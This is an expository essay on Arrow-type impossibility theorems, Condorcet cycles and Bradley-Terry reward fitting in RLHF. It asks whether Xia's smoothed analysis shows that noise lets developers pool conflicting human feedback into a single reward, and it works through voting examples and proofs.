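# Smoothed analysis of Arrow-type impossibility theorems and the pooling of conflicting human feedback into one reward

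## Background: Arrow's theorem, majority cycles and rewards learned from human feedback

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. Its best-known result is Arrow's impossibility theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a collective ranking can satisfy all of a short list of conditions, each of which looks modest on its own. For decades the theorem mattered mainly to welfare economists and people who study elections. It found a new application when AI companies began training language models on human judgments, because the people who supply those judgments often disagree and the usual training method reduces their judgments to a single score per answer.

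A more hopeful result comes from smoothed analysis, a technique from computer science for checking whether a worst case persists when a little random noise is added. Xia (2020), in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, applied it to voting and showed that in some settings certain classic paradoxes become vanishingly rare as the number of voters grows. Four premises, each of which can fail separately, are needed to conclude from this that noise removes the voting impossibilities and so lets AI developers usually pool conflicting feedback into a single score.

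Voters in voting theory correspond to raters in AI training, the people whose judgments go into the training data. Candidates correspond to responses, the model outputs that raters compare. There are n raters and m responses. A profile lists every rater's ranking of the same m responses.

### Arrow's theorem

Applied to raters ranking responses, Arrow's question is which procedures will produce a collective ranking whatever the individual rankings turn out to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their now standard form.

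Unrestricted domain requires the procedure to accept every possible profile. Even three raters and three responses give 2,197 profiles, because each rater can rank three responses in 13 ways if ties are allowed. The ordering condition requires the procedure to produce a ranking for every profile. Any two responses must be comparable, and the ranking must be transitive, which rules out loops. Transitivity means that if the ranking places a at least level with b, and b at least level with c, it also places a at least level with c.

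The Pareto condition is the mildest. It requires the collective ranking to put a above b if every rater strictly prefers a to b. Non-dictatorship forbids a procedure under which one particular rater's strict preferences prevail whatever the others think. A procedure that consulted only two of forty raters could still satisfy it.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which has drawn much of the controversy, requires that the collective order of two responses depend only on how raters order those two. Suppose three raters rank the responses abc, bca and cab, best first, and then change their rankings to bac, cab and bca. The first rater still prefers a to c, and the other two still prefer c to a, so IIA requires the same collective order of a and c both times. The Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by how many others each rater places below it, summed over raters,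 violates IIA. In the first profile, all three responses score 3. In the second, b scores 4, c scores 3 and a scores 2, so c now beats a instead of tying with it, only because raters moved b.

Arrow proved that with three or more responses, any procedure that accepts every profile, always returns a ranking, and respects both Pareto and IIA is a dictatorship, so no procedure meets all five conditions. With only two responses, simple majority voting meets them all.

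### Majority cycles

The profile abc, bca, cab also produces the oldest known problem in voting theory, a paradox the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. The first and third raters prefer a to b, so a beats b by two to one. The first and second prefer b to c, so b beats c. The second and third prefer c to a, so c beats a. The majority relation, which records the response most raters prefer in each pair, therefore forms a loop, called a Condorcet cycle. Each rater's ranking is consistent, and the inconsistency comes only from combining the rankings. Three raters can rank three responses without ties in 216 ways, and 12 of them produce a cycle.

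Majority rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except that its result is not always transitive. It satisfies IIA because comparing a with b requires counting only preferences between a and b. It satisfies Pareto because a unanimous group is a majority. It has no dictator as long as, for each rater, there is some profile in which the others outvote that rater. It can also be applied to any profile. With an odd number of raters and no ties in their rankings, the result is intransitive only when there is a majority cycle. Xia therefore remarks that if one can avoid Condorcet's paradox, majority rule can avoid Arrow's impossibility. This reduces a question about every possible procedure to the question of how often profiles with majority cycles occur.

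With an even number of raters, ties can make the majority preference intransitive even when there is no cycle of strict majorities. For example, if one rater ranks cab and another bca, they tie on a against b and on b against c, yet both prefer c to a.

Raters can disagree without creating a majority cycle. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that a cycle cannot arise when an odd number of raters judge the options along one common line and each rater likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite point in either direction. For example, if raters judged responses only by length in this way, some could want very short responses and others very long ones, and the majority relation would still be a ranking.

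Another way out of Arrow's theorem does not depend on what raters think. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) report, as the general lesson of the literature, that avoiding dictators, oligarchies and individual vetoes when combining rankings requires weakening IIA. Many usable rules then become available, but they can contradict one another. In their example, 23 people rank three options: four choose abc, four acb, nine bca, four cab and two cba. The majorities form a cycle. The Borda count returns cba. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, returns abc. Ranked pairs, which here discards the narrowest majority in the cycle, returns bca. Each rule puts a different option first and none is a dictatorship, so whoever chooses a rule must defend the choice on other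 grounds.

### From many comparisons to one reward

The training method at issue is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, which gives each response a single number. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses get higher numbers. RLHF once made up nearly all of the training a model received after its initial training on text. In the September 2026 version of the book, Lambert describes it as one component among several, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It is still the main tool for matching human preferences.

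OpenAI's InstructGPT models are the classic example of learning a reward from human feedback. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking therefore gave between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. The data for the reward model covered about 33,000 prompts.

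To get from comparisons to numbers, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, on which the chance of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference of their rewards:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma(r(a) - r(b)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Here r(a) is the reward of response a. If both responses have the same reward, the probability that a is chosen is one half, and it approaches one as r(a) increases relative to the other reward. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves it unchanged. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons.

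Disagreement enters through that average. Suppose many raters compare a with b, and a share p of them choose a. If d is the reward gap r(a) − r(b), the average loss on this pair is

$$-p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-d)$$

and it is smallest when σ(d) equals p, that is, when d = log(p/(1−p)). A 70–30 split yields a gap of about 0.85 and an even split yields none. Now consider two groups of raters. In one, everybody wavers and picks a 70 per cent of the time. In the other, seven people in ten always want a and the remaining three never do. The comparisons show the same split in both cases, and the fitted gap is the same. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe it, the usual method takes raters to be interchangeable and their conflicts to be noisy readings of a common truth. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*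 (2026) draws the consequence for a model trained on pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors: what the policy optimises is "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences".

Some of the disagreement is surely noise. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment with the method, reports significant disagreement even between raters who understood the task in similar ways and were trying to be consistent, especially when two responses were nearly alike. The InstructGPT contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. That figure does not separate disagreement caused by carelessness or indecision from settled differences over what makes a good answer.

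Numerical rewards cannot represent a majority cycle, because numbers are ordered. In the three-rater cycle, two thirds of raters prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c and two thirds prefer c to a. Fitting each pair separately would require a reward gap of log 2, about 0.69, at every step round the loop. But the gaps round a loop must add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive. Training still produces rewards when there is a cycle, and under idealised conditions those rewards follow the Borda count, as they do without one.

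The last step magnifies whatever the reward model has settled on. Developers reward the policy for high-scoring responses and penalise it for drifting from its starting point. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal solution of this trade-off: the trained policy produces a response y with probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where π_base is the starting policy and β sets how hard training pushes towards reward. With β at 1, the gap from a 70–30 split multiplies the odds of producing a rather than b by 7/3. With β at 5 it multiplies them by about 69. A minority of three in ten among the raters can leave almost no trace in what the finished model writes.

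### The argument under test

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) is the most direct attempt to apply Arrow's theorem to this process. Mishra treats raters as voters, restates Arrow's conditions for them, and infers that no voting rule lets developers train a model by RLHF while treating every rater equally. If that is the obstacle, evidence that it hardly ever arises would be very good news.

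1. What could block a single reward is an Arrow-type impossibility.
2. Such impossibilities sit on contrived profiles, which a little noise removes.
3. Feedback datasets have the size and shape that the theorems about noise assume.
4. Real disagreement among raters behaves like the noise in those theorems.

From these it should follow that disagreement rarely blocks the pooling of feedback into one reward.

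The reply borrows its first premise from the pessimists. Arrow's theorem rules out only a procedure that meets all the conditions on every profile, so developers can still use procedures that return some ranking or reward, as they always have. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, warn against naively reading impossibility results as making direct public input untenable, and argue that which conditions are worth having depends heavily on the decision at hand. Mishra's starkest conclusion, that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible", comes from a theorem of Amartya Sen's rather than Arrow's. Sen proved that no method can accept every profile, satisfy the Pareto condition, and let at least two people each decide a private matter of their own. Xia's two main theorems concern Condorcet's paradox and the difficulty of breaking ties fairly, so they don't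 address Sen's result.

Smoothed analysis bears on the second premise. In Xia's framework, an adversary chooses the raters' true preferences to make a paradox as likely as possible, and random noise then disturbs each rater's ranking. The analysis measures how likely a paradox is after the noise. Xia's conclusion is more cautious than the premise. In the paper's introduction, Xia writes that the paradox and the impossibility "may not be a big concern in practice in some natural settings". The abstract omits "in some natural settings", which may have encouraged the stronger reading. The omission matters because Xia's theorem on cycles also covers a case where noise does not make them vanish.

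Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, come close to applying smoothed analysis to reward learning. They assume that raters rank responses noisily according to how much each is worth to them, using a model that reduces to Bradley-Terry for pairwise comparisons. They present the work both as a kind of smoothed analysis and as relevant to RLHF. They study distortion, which is how far the welfare from a voting rule can fall short of the best available, and prove a bound on it for the Borda count that does not depend on m. This is encouraging for anyone who pools feedback, but it does not establish the second premise, because a bound on lost welfare does not determine how often cycles occur.

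As for the third premise, Xia's theorems hold the number of responses, m, fixed, let the number of raters, n, grow without limit, and have every rater rank every response. This roughly describes an election. Feedback data, as Dai and Fleisig point out, come from an unlimited space of possible responses, each rater sees only a small part of it, and nothing guarantees which raters compare which responses. Whether m or n grows matters a great deal, because if each rater's ranking is drawn independently and uniformly from all rankings (impartial culture), the probability of a Condorcet cycle approaches one as m increases, according to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025).

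The fourth premise allows raters to disagree as deeply as they like. In Xia's model, the adversary may sort their true preferences into fixed camps or any other pattern. The noise, however, must be independent from one rater to the next, so that one person's mistake carries no information about another's. Raters who work from the same instruction sheet, or who share a bias toward long answers, may well err in the same direction, which would violate the premise.

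## What it means for aggregation into one reward to be blocked

According to premise 1, an Arrow-type impossibility could block a single reward. "Block" can mean three things. Conflicting labels might leave training with no reward to return. Training might return a reward even though no possible reward agrees with the majority relation. Or training might produce a usable reward through a procedure that violates one of Arrow's conditions. Noise in the raters' rankings affects these problems differently.

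### Training returns a reward however much raters disagree

Disagreement raises the minimum average loss of a Bradley-Terry fit, but the minimum still exists. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the rewards at this minimum rank the responses by Borda count when the labels depend on something the reward model cannot observe, such as which rater supplied them.

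The proof needs only a little calculus. Suppose developers compare every pair of responses equally often, and let P(a ≻ c) be the share of raters who prefer a to c. At the lowest point of the loss, a tiny change in r(a) makes no difference, which gives for every response a

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma(r(a) - r(c)) = \sum_{c \neq a} P(a \succ c)$$

The left side adds up the wins that the fitted rewards predict for a, and the right side adds up the wins a actually gets, which is a's Borda count divided by n. So the fit must match each response's total, though it can be wrong about individual pairs.

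Adding one half to both sides, as if a were also compared with itself and tied, turns the left side into f(r(a)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(c)) over all responses c. The function f is the same for every response and always increases with t, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. Halpern and colleagues, who give this version of the proof, trace the equation back to Ernst Zermelo; Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it. The early versions assumed that people choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes, but the proof does not use that assumption, so the result also covers raters with fixed and opposite views.

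For this result, Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any number. But real reward models compute that number from features of the text. According to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), rewards that are linear in fixed features cannot implement the Borda count and can violate even the Pareto condition.

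The loss must also have a lowest point. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) sets out the exact condition, which L. R. Ford proved in 1957. Finite estimates exist, and are unique once the zero point is fixed, if and only if a chain of recorded wins leads from each response to every other. If every rater prefers a to everything else, no chain leads back to a, and the loss keeps falling as r(a) grows without limit. In the cyclic profile abc, bca, cab, every response beats each of the others in at least one rater's ranking, so the condition holds. Unanimity or gaps in the comparisons, rather than conflict, can therefore prevent a finite fit. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a penalty on large rewards, which ensures that the loss always has exactly one lowest point. The rewards there still follow the Borda order.

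### A cycle rules out any reward that matches the majorities

A developer might want the reward not only to assign each response a number but also to respect majorities, so that r(a) exceeds r(b) whenever more than half of the raters prefer a to b. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that such a reward exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. The theorem assumes that no two responses tie in a majority vote, which is always true when an odd number of raters submit rankings without ties.

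One direction is immediate, because numbers are ordered and so cannot follow a loop.

Conversely, suppose there is no cycle. We can then build a list in which each response beats the next. We start with any response and add the others one at a time, placing each new one immediately before the first response on the list that it beats, or at the end if it beats none. Any response just ahead of the new one must beat it, so each response on the list still beats the next. Once all m responses are on the list, each must beat every response further down, because a lower response that beat a higher one would create a cycle. If we then assign the rewards m, m − 1 and so on down to 1 in list order, the order of the rewards agrees with every majority.

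To check for cycles, it is enough to look at sets of three responses. In a longer cycle, the first response, a, beats the second, b, and the last, z, beats a. If b beats z, then a, b and z form a cycle of three. If z beats b, leaving out a gives a shorter cycle, and the same argument applies to it.

The theorem concerns only the order of the rewards, not how they are computed. When there is a cycle, therefore, no method of training a single reward can work, even with a different loss or a larger reward model. Without a cycle, a suitable reward exists, but training is not guaranteed to find it.

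Matching majorities is also far easier than matching percentages. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies the problem of matching percentages. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer a to b, and 60 per cent prefer b to c. Each split has odds of 1.5, and odds multiply along a chain in a Bradley-Terry model. A model that fits both splits exactly must therefore predict odds of 2.25 for a over c, which means that about 69 per cent of raters prefer a to c. If the actual percentage is different, the rewards mispredict at least one pair, even when the majority preferences don't form a cycle.

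In the three-rater cycle, all three Borda counts are equal, so the fitted rewards are equal and the model predicts an even split on each pair, although the raters divide two to one. Its average loss is 0.693, whereas a model that predicted each pair separately would reach 0.637. A developer watching the loss fall during training would have trouble telling this cycle from ordinary disagreement.

Dong and colleagues add that a reward model's features determine which cycles affect it. If the features do not distinguish a from c, both responses must get the same reward, which removes the cycle but makes the model's prediction for that pair wrong. Richer features remove the error but can expose more cycles.

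This is closer to Condorcet's paradox than to Arrow's theorem, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* draws the same distinction. Arrow placed conditions on the aggregation procedure, while the only requirement here is that the rewards agree with the majority relation. Whether they can depends entirely on the profile.

### Five raters, three colours and no cycle

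Arrow's conditions can fail even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which five people rank colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats both red and green by three to two, and red beats green unanimously, so rewards of 3 for blue, 2 for red and 1 for green would agree with every majority. But the Borda counts are 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green, so a Bradley-Terry fit puts red first.

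Solving the equations for this profile puts red's reward 0.31 above blue's, and blue's 1.24 above green's. The rewards then imply the following splits:

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first colour | Share the fitted rewards predict |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |

The fit gets red's total right, since 58 and 82 add up to 140, as do 40 and 100. But it understates red's support against green and overstates it against blue by the same amount.

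Removing green leaves only the comparison of red with blue, which blue wins by three to two, and the fit now puts blue 0.41 above red. Their order has flipped even though nobody changed their mind about red and blue. Training the policy on these rewards magnifies the flip. With β at 5, training without green multiplies the odds of producing blue rather than red by about 7.6, while training with green among the options multiplies the odds of producing red rather than blue by about 4.6.

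Strictly speaking, IIA compares two profiles of the same responses, not a longer list with a shorter one, so the example needs a small change. If the two raters who put green second move it to last place, the Borda counts become 8 for blue, 7 for red and 0 for green. Blue now comes first, even though all five raters still order red and blue as they did before. Neither profile contains a cycle.

The result also depends on how developers choose which responses to compare. In Halpern and colleagues' more general form of the Borda theorem, a response's score is its average share of wins against the sampled responses. For these five raters, red comes first if green makes up more than a fifth of the sample, and blue comes first if green makes up less. A language model that generates many variants of green would therefore favour red. Conitzer and colleagues think near-duplicates deserve particular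 attention in chatbots, where two responses are often very similar, and they note that the Borda count handles them badly. Missing comparisons can also distort the ranking. If nobody ever compares red with green, the fit puts blue first and ties red with green, although all five raters prefer red to green.

People can disagree about whether red's victory is a defect. Nobody ranks red last, while two of the five raters rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as rewarding broad acceptability over a narrow majority, and someone who wants a chatbot that few people object to might well choose red. But this defence relies on green to measure how much the two raters dislike blue, and in feedback data green is just something a model produced.

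*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes the general point that a Bradley-Terry fit violates IIA because the fitted order of two responses depends on the other comparisons in the dataset. Arrow's other requirements still hold under the idealised conditions of the Borda theorem, since the Borda count accepts every profile, always returns a ranking, has no dictator and satisfies the Pareto condition.

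Other ways of processing the labels cause this problem on fewer profiles. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the rewards. The fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in majority contests. Blue wins both of its contests, so it comes first. Dong and colleagues cite a related finding that the fit respects pairwise majorities when a single rater labels each pair, though the "majority" on each pair is then just one person.

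*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents training losses that correspond to Copeland and to the Kemeny rule, which selects the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the raters' pairwise preferences. When the majority relation has no cycles or ties, both rules reproduce it, so the collective order of a and b depends only on which of them the majority prefers, as IIA requires. Either rule can therefore violate IIA only when at least one of the two profiles being compared has a cycle or a tie. The Borda count can violate IIA even when neither profile has a cycle or a tie.

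### Mishra's argument and the replies to it

Mishra asks which rule for combining raters' rankings is best, and answers with Arrow's theorem that none meets every condition. In Mishra's model, each rater has a private reward function that generates their ranking of possible outputs. Mishra gives an example in which two rules select different outputs. In this population, 30 per cent rank the outputs abc, 45 per cent bca and 25 per cent cab. Counting first places selects b. Eliminating c, which has the fewest first places, and transferring its votes selects a by 55 to 45. The paper attributes these two outcomes to the wrong rules.

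One consequence, in Mishra's view, is that two companies whose raters held consistent preferences could still produce differently aligned models because they pooled the labels differently. Mishra therefore wants developers to disclose their voting rules, for instance in each model's published documentation.

That is a sensible recommendation, but Arrow's theorem does not show that every rule is too poor to use. The illustration is also a little misleading because it is a Condorcet cycle: a beats b by 55 to 45, b beats c by 75 to 25, and c beats a by 70 to 30. A reader could easily conclude that Arrow's problem arises only with cycles, but the colour example shows that it arises for the Borda count without one.

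Dai and Fleisig reply that not all voting conditions carry over to reward models unchanged. An election picks a winner from a fixed list, whereas a reward model has to score responses nobody has seen, on behalf of people who never took part. Dai and Fleisig drop some conditions, such as the requirement to avoid ties, and restate others in terms of scores. Unanimity becomes the requirement that if every potential rater values one response above another by more than a certain margin, the model's scores for the two must differ by more than that margin too.

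Their version of Condorcet consistency departs furthest from the original. It replaces the head count with the average, over the population, of how much more people value one response than another. Such averages cannot form a cycle, so some reward always satisfies the restated condition. However, the condition now depends on strength of preference, which a simple comparison does not record.

Conitzer and colleagues keep the original problem and recommend deciding openly which condition to relax. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks the responses to each prompt, and an explicit voting rule combines the rankings before the reward model is trained. This meets Mishra's complaint about undisclosed rules, but it doesn't settle which condition to relax. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, also treat the training loss as a voting rule, which developers adopt whether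 or not they acknowledge it.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues would give up the single reward instead. They propose that the model draw its responses from a maximal lottery, a probability distribution that no other distribution beats on average in head-to-head votes. They cite earlier work in voting theory to report that maximal lotteries satisfy probabilistic counterparts of Arrow's main conditions. With the five raters, the lottery always produces blue. This may be a good way to train a model, but it does not support the claim that one reward is usually enough.

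Another reply is that Arrow's theorem applies only because rankings carry no information about strength of preference. If raters could score every response on a common scale and the collective score were the average, the order of a and b would depend only on their scores, a unanimous preference would always prevail, no rater would be a dictator, and the collective ranking could not cycle. But the scores have to mean the same thing from person to person, because multiplying one rater's scores by ten would make that rater dominate the average. Raters can also exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues describe a rater who thinks a response deserves a 3 and expects two others to each give it a 6. By reporting 0, the rater pulls the average down from 5 to 4, closer to 3.

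Pairwise labels do not supply such scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical populations in which everyone values a at 0. In the first, half the people value b at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In the second, half value b at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. Both populations split evenly between a and b, so any method that learns only from comparisons must give the same answer for both, and that answer will be wrong for one of them. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) extends the point to choosing between models. A tally of which model gave the better response to each prompt omits how much each prompt matters. One prompt might be a critical medical question, on which avoiding a false answer matters far more than a small improvement elsewhere.

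A 70–30 split between two responses produces a larger gap in fitted reward than a 60–40 split, and the size of the gap sometimes reflects how strongly raters prefer one response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the differences between raters are independent random noise, with the same distribution for every response, the fitted order matches the order of average value. In that case, a lopsided split is evidence that one response is better by the raters' shared standard. But if the same split comes from two fixed camps, the gap reflects only how many people are in each. Comparisons therefore carry cardinal information when disagreement is mostly noise, which is also when there is the least real conflict to pool.

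### Which kind of block noise could remove

Condorcet cycles suit smoothed analysis because a profile either contains one or does not. If noise makes cycles rare, then by the theorem on majorities, a reward that agrees with the majority relation almost always exists. Premise 1 therefore works best if "blocked" means that no such reward exists, although the impossibility is then strictly Condorcet's rather than Arrow's.

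Training returns a reward even when raters conflict, so noise has nothing to repair in that step. IIA is a condition on how a rule treats pairs of profiles, so a rule that violates it on some pair does so regardless of how the raters' rankings came about. But the rule determines how often the violation shows up in noisy profiles. With Copeland or Kemeny, every violation involves a cycle or a tie, so evidence that noise makes both rare would be directly relevant.

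It would not be enough with the Borda count. Suppose a large number of raters divide as the five did, with 40 per cent ranking red, green, blue and 60 per cent ranking blue, red, green. If each has a one in ten chance of submitting a completely random ranking instead, then on average 59 per cent still rank blue above red, but red still has the higher Borda count, at 1.36 points per rater against 1.18. As the number of raters grows, the actual figures approach these averages, and it becomes almost certain that the fit will put red above blue against the majority's preference.

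## Smoothed analysis and its transfer to voting

The example of the large group divided over red and blue used one starting profile and one kind of noise. Premise 2 is the broader claim that every troublesome profile is contrived and that a little noise removes it. Computer scientists developed smoothed analysis to explain a similar case, in which an algorithm seemed to fail only on contrived inputs.

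### Why a slow algorithm runs fast

Linear programming maximizes a linear quantity, such as profit, within a set of linear limits. Geometrically, the limits enclose a many-sided solid, and the best solution lies at one of its corners. The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, walks from corner to corner, improving the quantity until no further improvement is possible. It works very well in practice, but for almost every deterministic rule for choosing the next corner, mathematicians have constructed solids on which the walk takes exponentially many steps.

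Spielman and Teng (2008), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, trace the puzzle to the two usual ways of judging an algorithm. Worst-case analysis judges it by its slowest input, however artificial. Average-case analysis uses its expected running time on random inputs. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, several researchers proved that the simplex method is fast by that second measure. Spielman and Teng thought this explained little, because real inputs may look nothing like random ones. They quote the mathematician Alan Edelman, who called it a mistake to link a random matrix with "the intuitive notion of a 'typical' matrix".

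Their own measure combines the two. An adversary picks the worst possible starting input, nature adds a little Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to its numbers, and the analyst takes the expected running time over the noise. Write T(x) for the running time on input x, and consider all inputs of a given size:

| Analysis | Running time |
|---|---|
| Worst case | $\max_x T(x)$ |
| Average case | $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\, T(x)$ |
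| Smoothed | $\max_x \mathbb{E}_g\, T(x + \sigma \lVert x \rVert g)$ |

μ is the chosen distribution of random inputs, g is the Gaussian noise, and σ sets the amount of noise relative to the magnitude of the input, ‖x‖. When σ is zero, the smoothed formula gives the worst case. When σ is so large that the noise swamps x, it gives an average case. In between, the noisy input stays close to the adversary's input, so a good smoothed bound means that the algorithm does well on almost all inputs in every small neighbourhood. An average-case bound doesn't guarantee this, because a small neighbourhood contains only a tiny fraction of the random inputs.

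Spielman and Teng proved that, after noise is added to the problem, one variant of the simplex method has an expected running time at most polynomial in the problem's size and 1/σ. Intuitively, walks are long when many corners are nearly flat, because rounding each one makes little progress, and noise makes most corners sharper. In the SciLogs interview *What is smoothed analysis?*, Spielman recalls Teng's image of someone trying, and failing, to build a slow example while wearing boxing gloves.

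The theorem explains the speed only roughly. The geometric core of the proof is a bound on the number of corners in a two-dimensional shadow of the solid. Spielman and Teng's survey, also titled *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, gives this bound as 58,888,678·kd³/σ⁶ for k limits, d variables and noise level σ, so halving the noise multiplies it by 64. The bound is too loose to predict running times, but it shows that slow inputs are rare near every starting point. Premise 2 needs the same kind of statement about profiles.

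### From inputs to profiles

In 2020, two groups independently proposed applying smoothed analysis to voting. Baumeister, Hogrebe and Rothe (2020), in *Towards Reality*, complained that research on computing voting rules relies too persistently on worst cases, and suggested smoothed analysis as a middle ground. Their short paper, written for a conference track on speculative ideas, mentioned voting paradoxes and ties as possible applications but proved nothing about them. Xia built a full framework and proved theorems in it.

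*The Smoothed Complexity of Computing Kemeny and Slater Rankings* (2020) soon followed up on the computational side of the proposal. It considers the Kemeny rule, whose ranking is so hard to compute in the worst case that no known method is fast on every profile. Under mild assumptions, the ranking remains hard to compute even with noise. Xia's framework is the relevant one for premise 2, which concerns whether a paradox occurs at all, not how long a ranking takes to compute.

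Xia's model has four ingredients:

1. The analyst fixes a set Π of probability distributions over the m! possible rankings. Each distribution describes how one rater might answer.
2. An adversary assigns a distribution from Π to each of the n raters, in any combination, and may give several raters the same one.
3. Each rater's ranking is a random draw from that rater's distribution, independent of all the other draws. Together the draws form the profile P.
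4. A function S(P) equals 1 if the property of interest, such as the absence of a Condorcet cycle, holds at P, and 0 if it does not.

The smoothed likelihood of the property is then

$$\inf_{(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n) \in \Pi^n} \Pr\big[S(P) = 1\big]$$

where π₁ to πₙ are the distributions the adversary assigns. The infimum is the lowest probability that the adversary can reach or approach. It takes the place of the maximum in Spielman and Teng's formula because a high running time is bad while a high probability of avoiding a paradox is good.

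A small case makes this concrete. Xia and Zheng (2022), in *Beyond the Worst Case*, define a simple noise model, α-impartial culture, in which each rater submits their starting ranking with probability 1 − α and otherwise submits a ranking drawn uniformly at random. The red-and-blue group had this noise with α at 0.1. Now take three raters and three responses. The adversary's best move is to start from the cyclic profile abc, bca, cab. With α at 0.1, each rater ends up with their starting ranking with probability 0.917, because a random draw sometimes returns it. All three do so 77 per cent of the time, and the cycle survives. Random changes can also produce a different cyclic profile, but that adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. The smoothed likelihood of avoiding a cycle is therefore 23 per cent. The same calculation for other values of α gives:

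| Chance of a random replacement, α | Smoothed likelihood of no cycle, n = m = 3 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 78% |
| 1 | 94% |

At α = 0 this is worst-case analysis, and the property fails because a cyclic profile exists. At α = 1 the adversary has no influence and every ranking is equally likely. Xia and Zheng note more generally that changing Π moves the analysis smoothly from average-case to worst-case. Three raters are far too few for Xia's theorems to apply.

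### Strict positivity and closedness

Xia's main theorems place two conditions on Π. One is strict positivity, which means that for some fixed ε > 0, every distribution in Π gives every ranking a probability of at least ε. In the example with α = 0.1, ε can be as high as 1/60.

Requiring strictly positive distributions excludes raters who never make certain mistakes. If a doctor rating medical answers would never put a dangerous one first, no strictly positive distribution describes that doctor exactly. The requirement also excludes some natural kinds of noise. Xia and Zheng consider a model in which raters are sure of their favourites but unsure about the rest, so noise shuffles only the lower part of each ranking, and any ranking with a different top choice has probability zero.

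The same lower bound ε on the probability of each ranking must also hold for every distribution in Π. If Π contains α-impartial culture for every α above zero, each distribution gives every ranking a positive probability, but the adversary can choose α as small as they like, so no single ε works for all of them. Xia's examples avoid this by setting a minimum level of noise.

Closedness is a more technical condition, which requires a set of distributions to contain its limits. Suppose every distribution in Π makes a rater more likely than not to prefer a to b, but with no smallest margin, so that the set includes probabilities of 51, 50.1, 50.01 per cent and so on, but not 50. This set is not closed, even if it is strictly positive. As the number of raters grows, the adversary can keep moving closer to 50 per cent. With a million raters, chance alone shifts the share who prefer a by about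 0.05 percentage points, so an excess of 0.001 points would leave a majority for a and a majority for b almost equally likely. Closedness brings the 50 per cent case into the set, so the theorem must cover it. It also means that the adversary can reach the infimum, which is therefore a minimum.

These conditions limit the form of the noise but do not require much noise. Strict positivity holds whether the minimum probability is one in a billion or one in sixty.

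### The older ways round the worst case

Voting theorists had already tried to escape the impossibilities in two ways. One was to calculate how often a paradox occurs when rankings are drawn from a particular distribution, most often impartial culture. In Xia's model, impartial culture corresponds to a set Π that contains only the uniform distribution, so the adversary has no choice to make.

In slides on the 2020 paper, Xia labels this approach "unrealistic". Under impartial culture, a clear answer and a garbled one are equally likely to come first in any rater's ranking, and no two raters are more alike than any other two. Real raters presumably agree on a good deal and may disagree in groups, so a calculation under impartial culture could be wrong in either direction about real feedback. Xia and Zheng report the same criticism of any model that draws all rankings from a single distribution,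 and Xia knew of no probabilistic model that had won wide acceptance. The analyst can avoid guessing how views are distributed by letting an adversary choose any assignment from Π and looking for a guarantee that covers them all.

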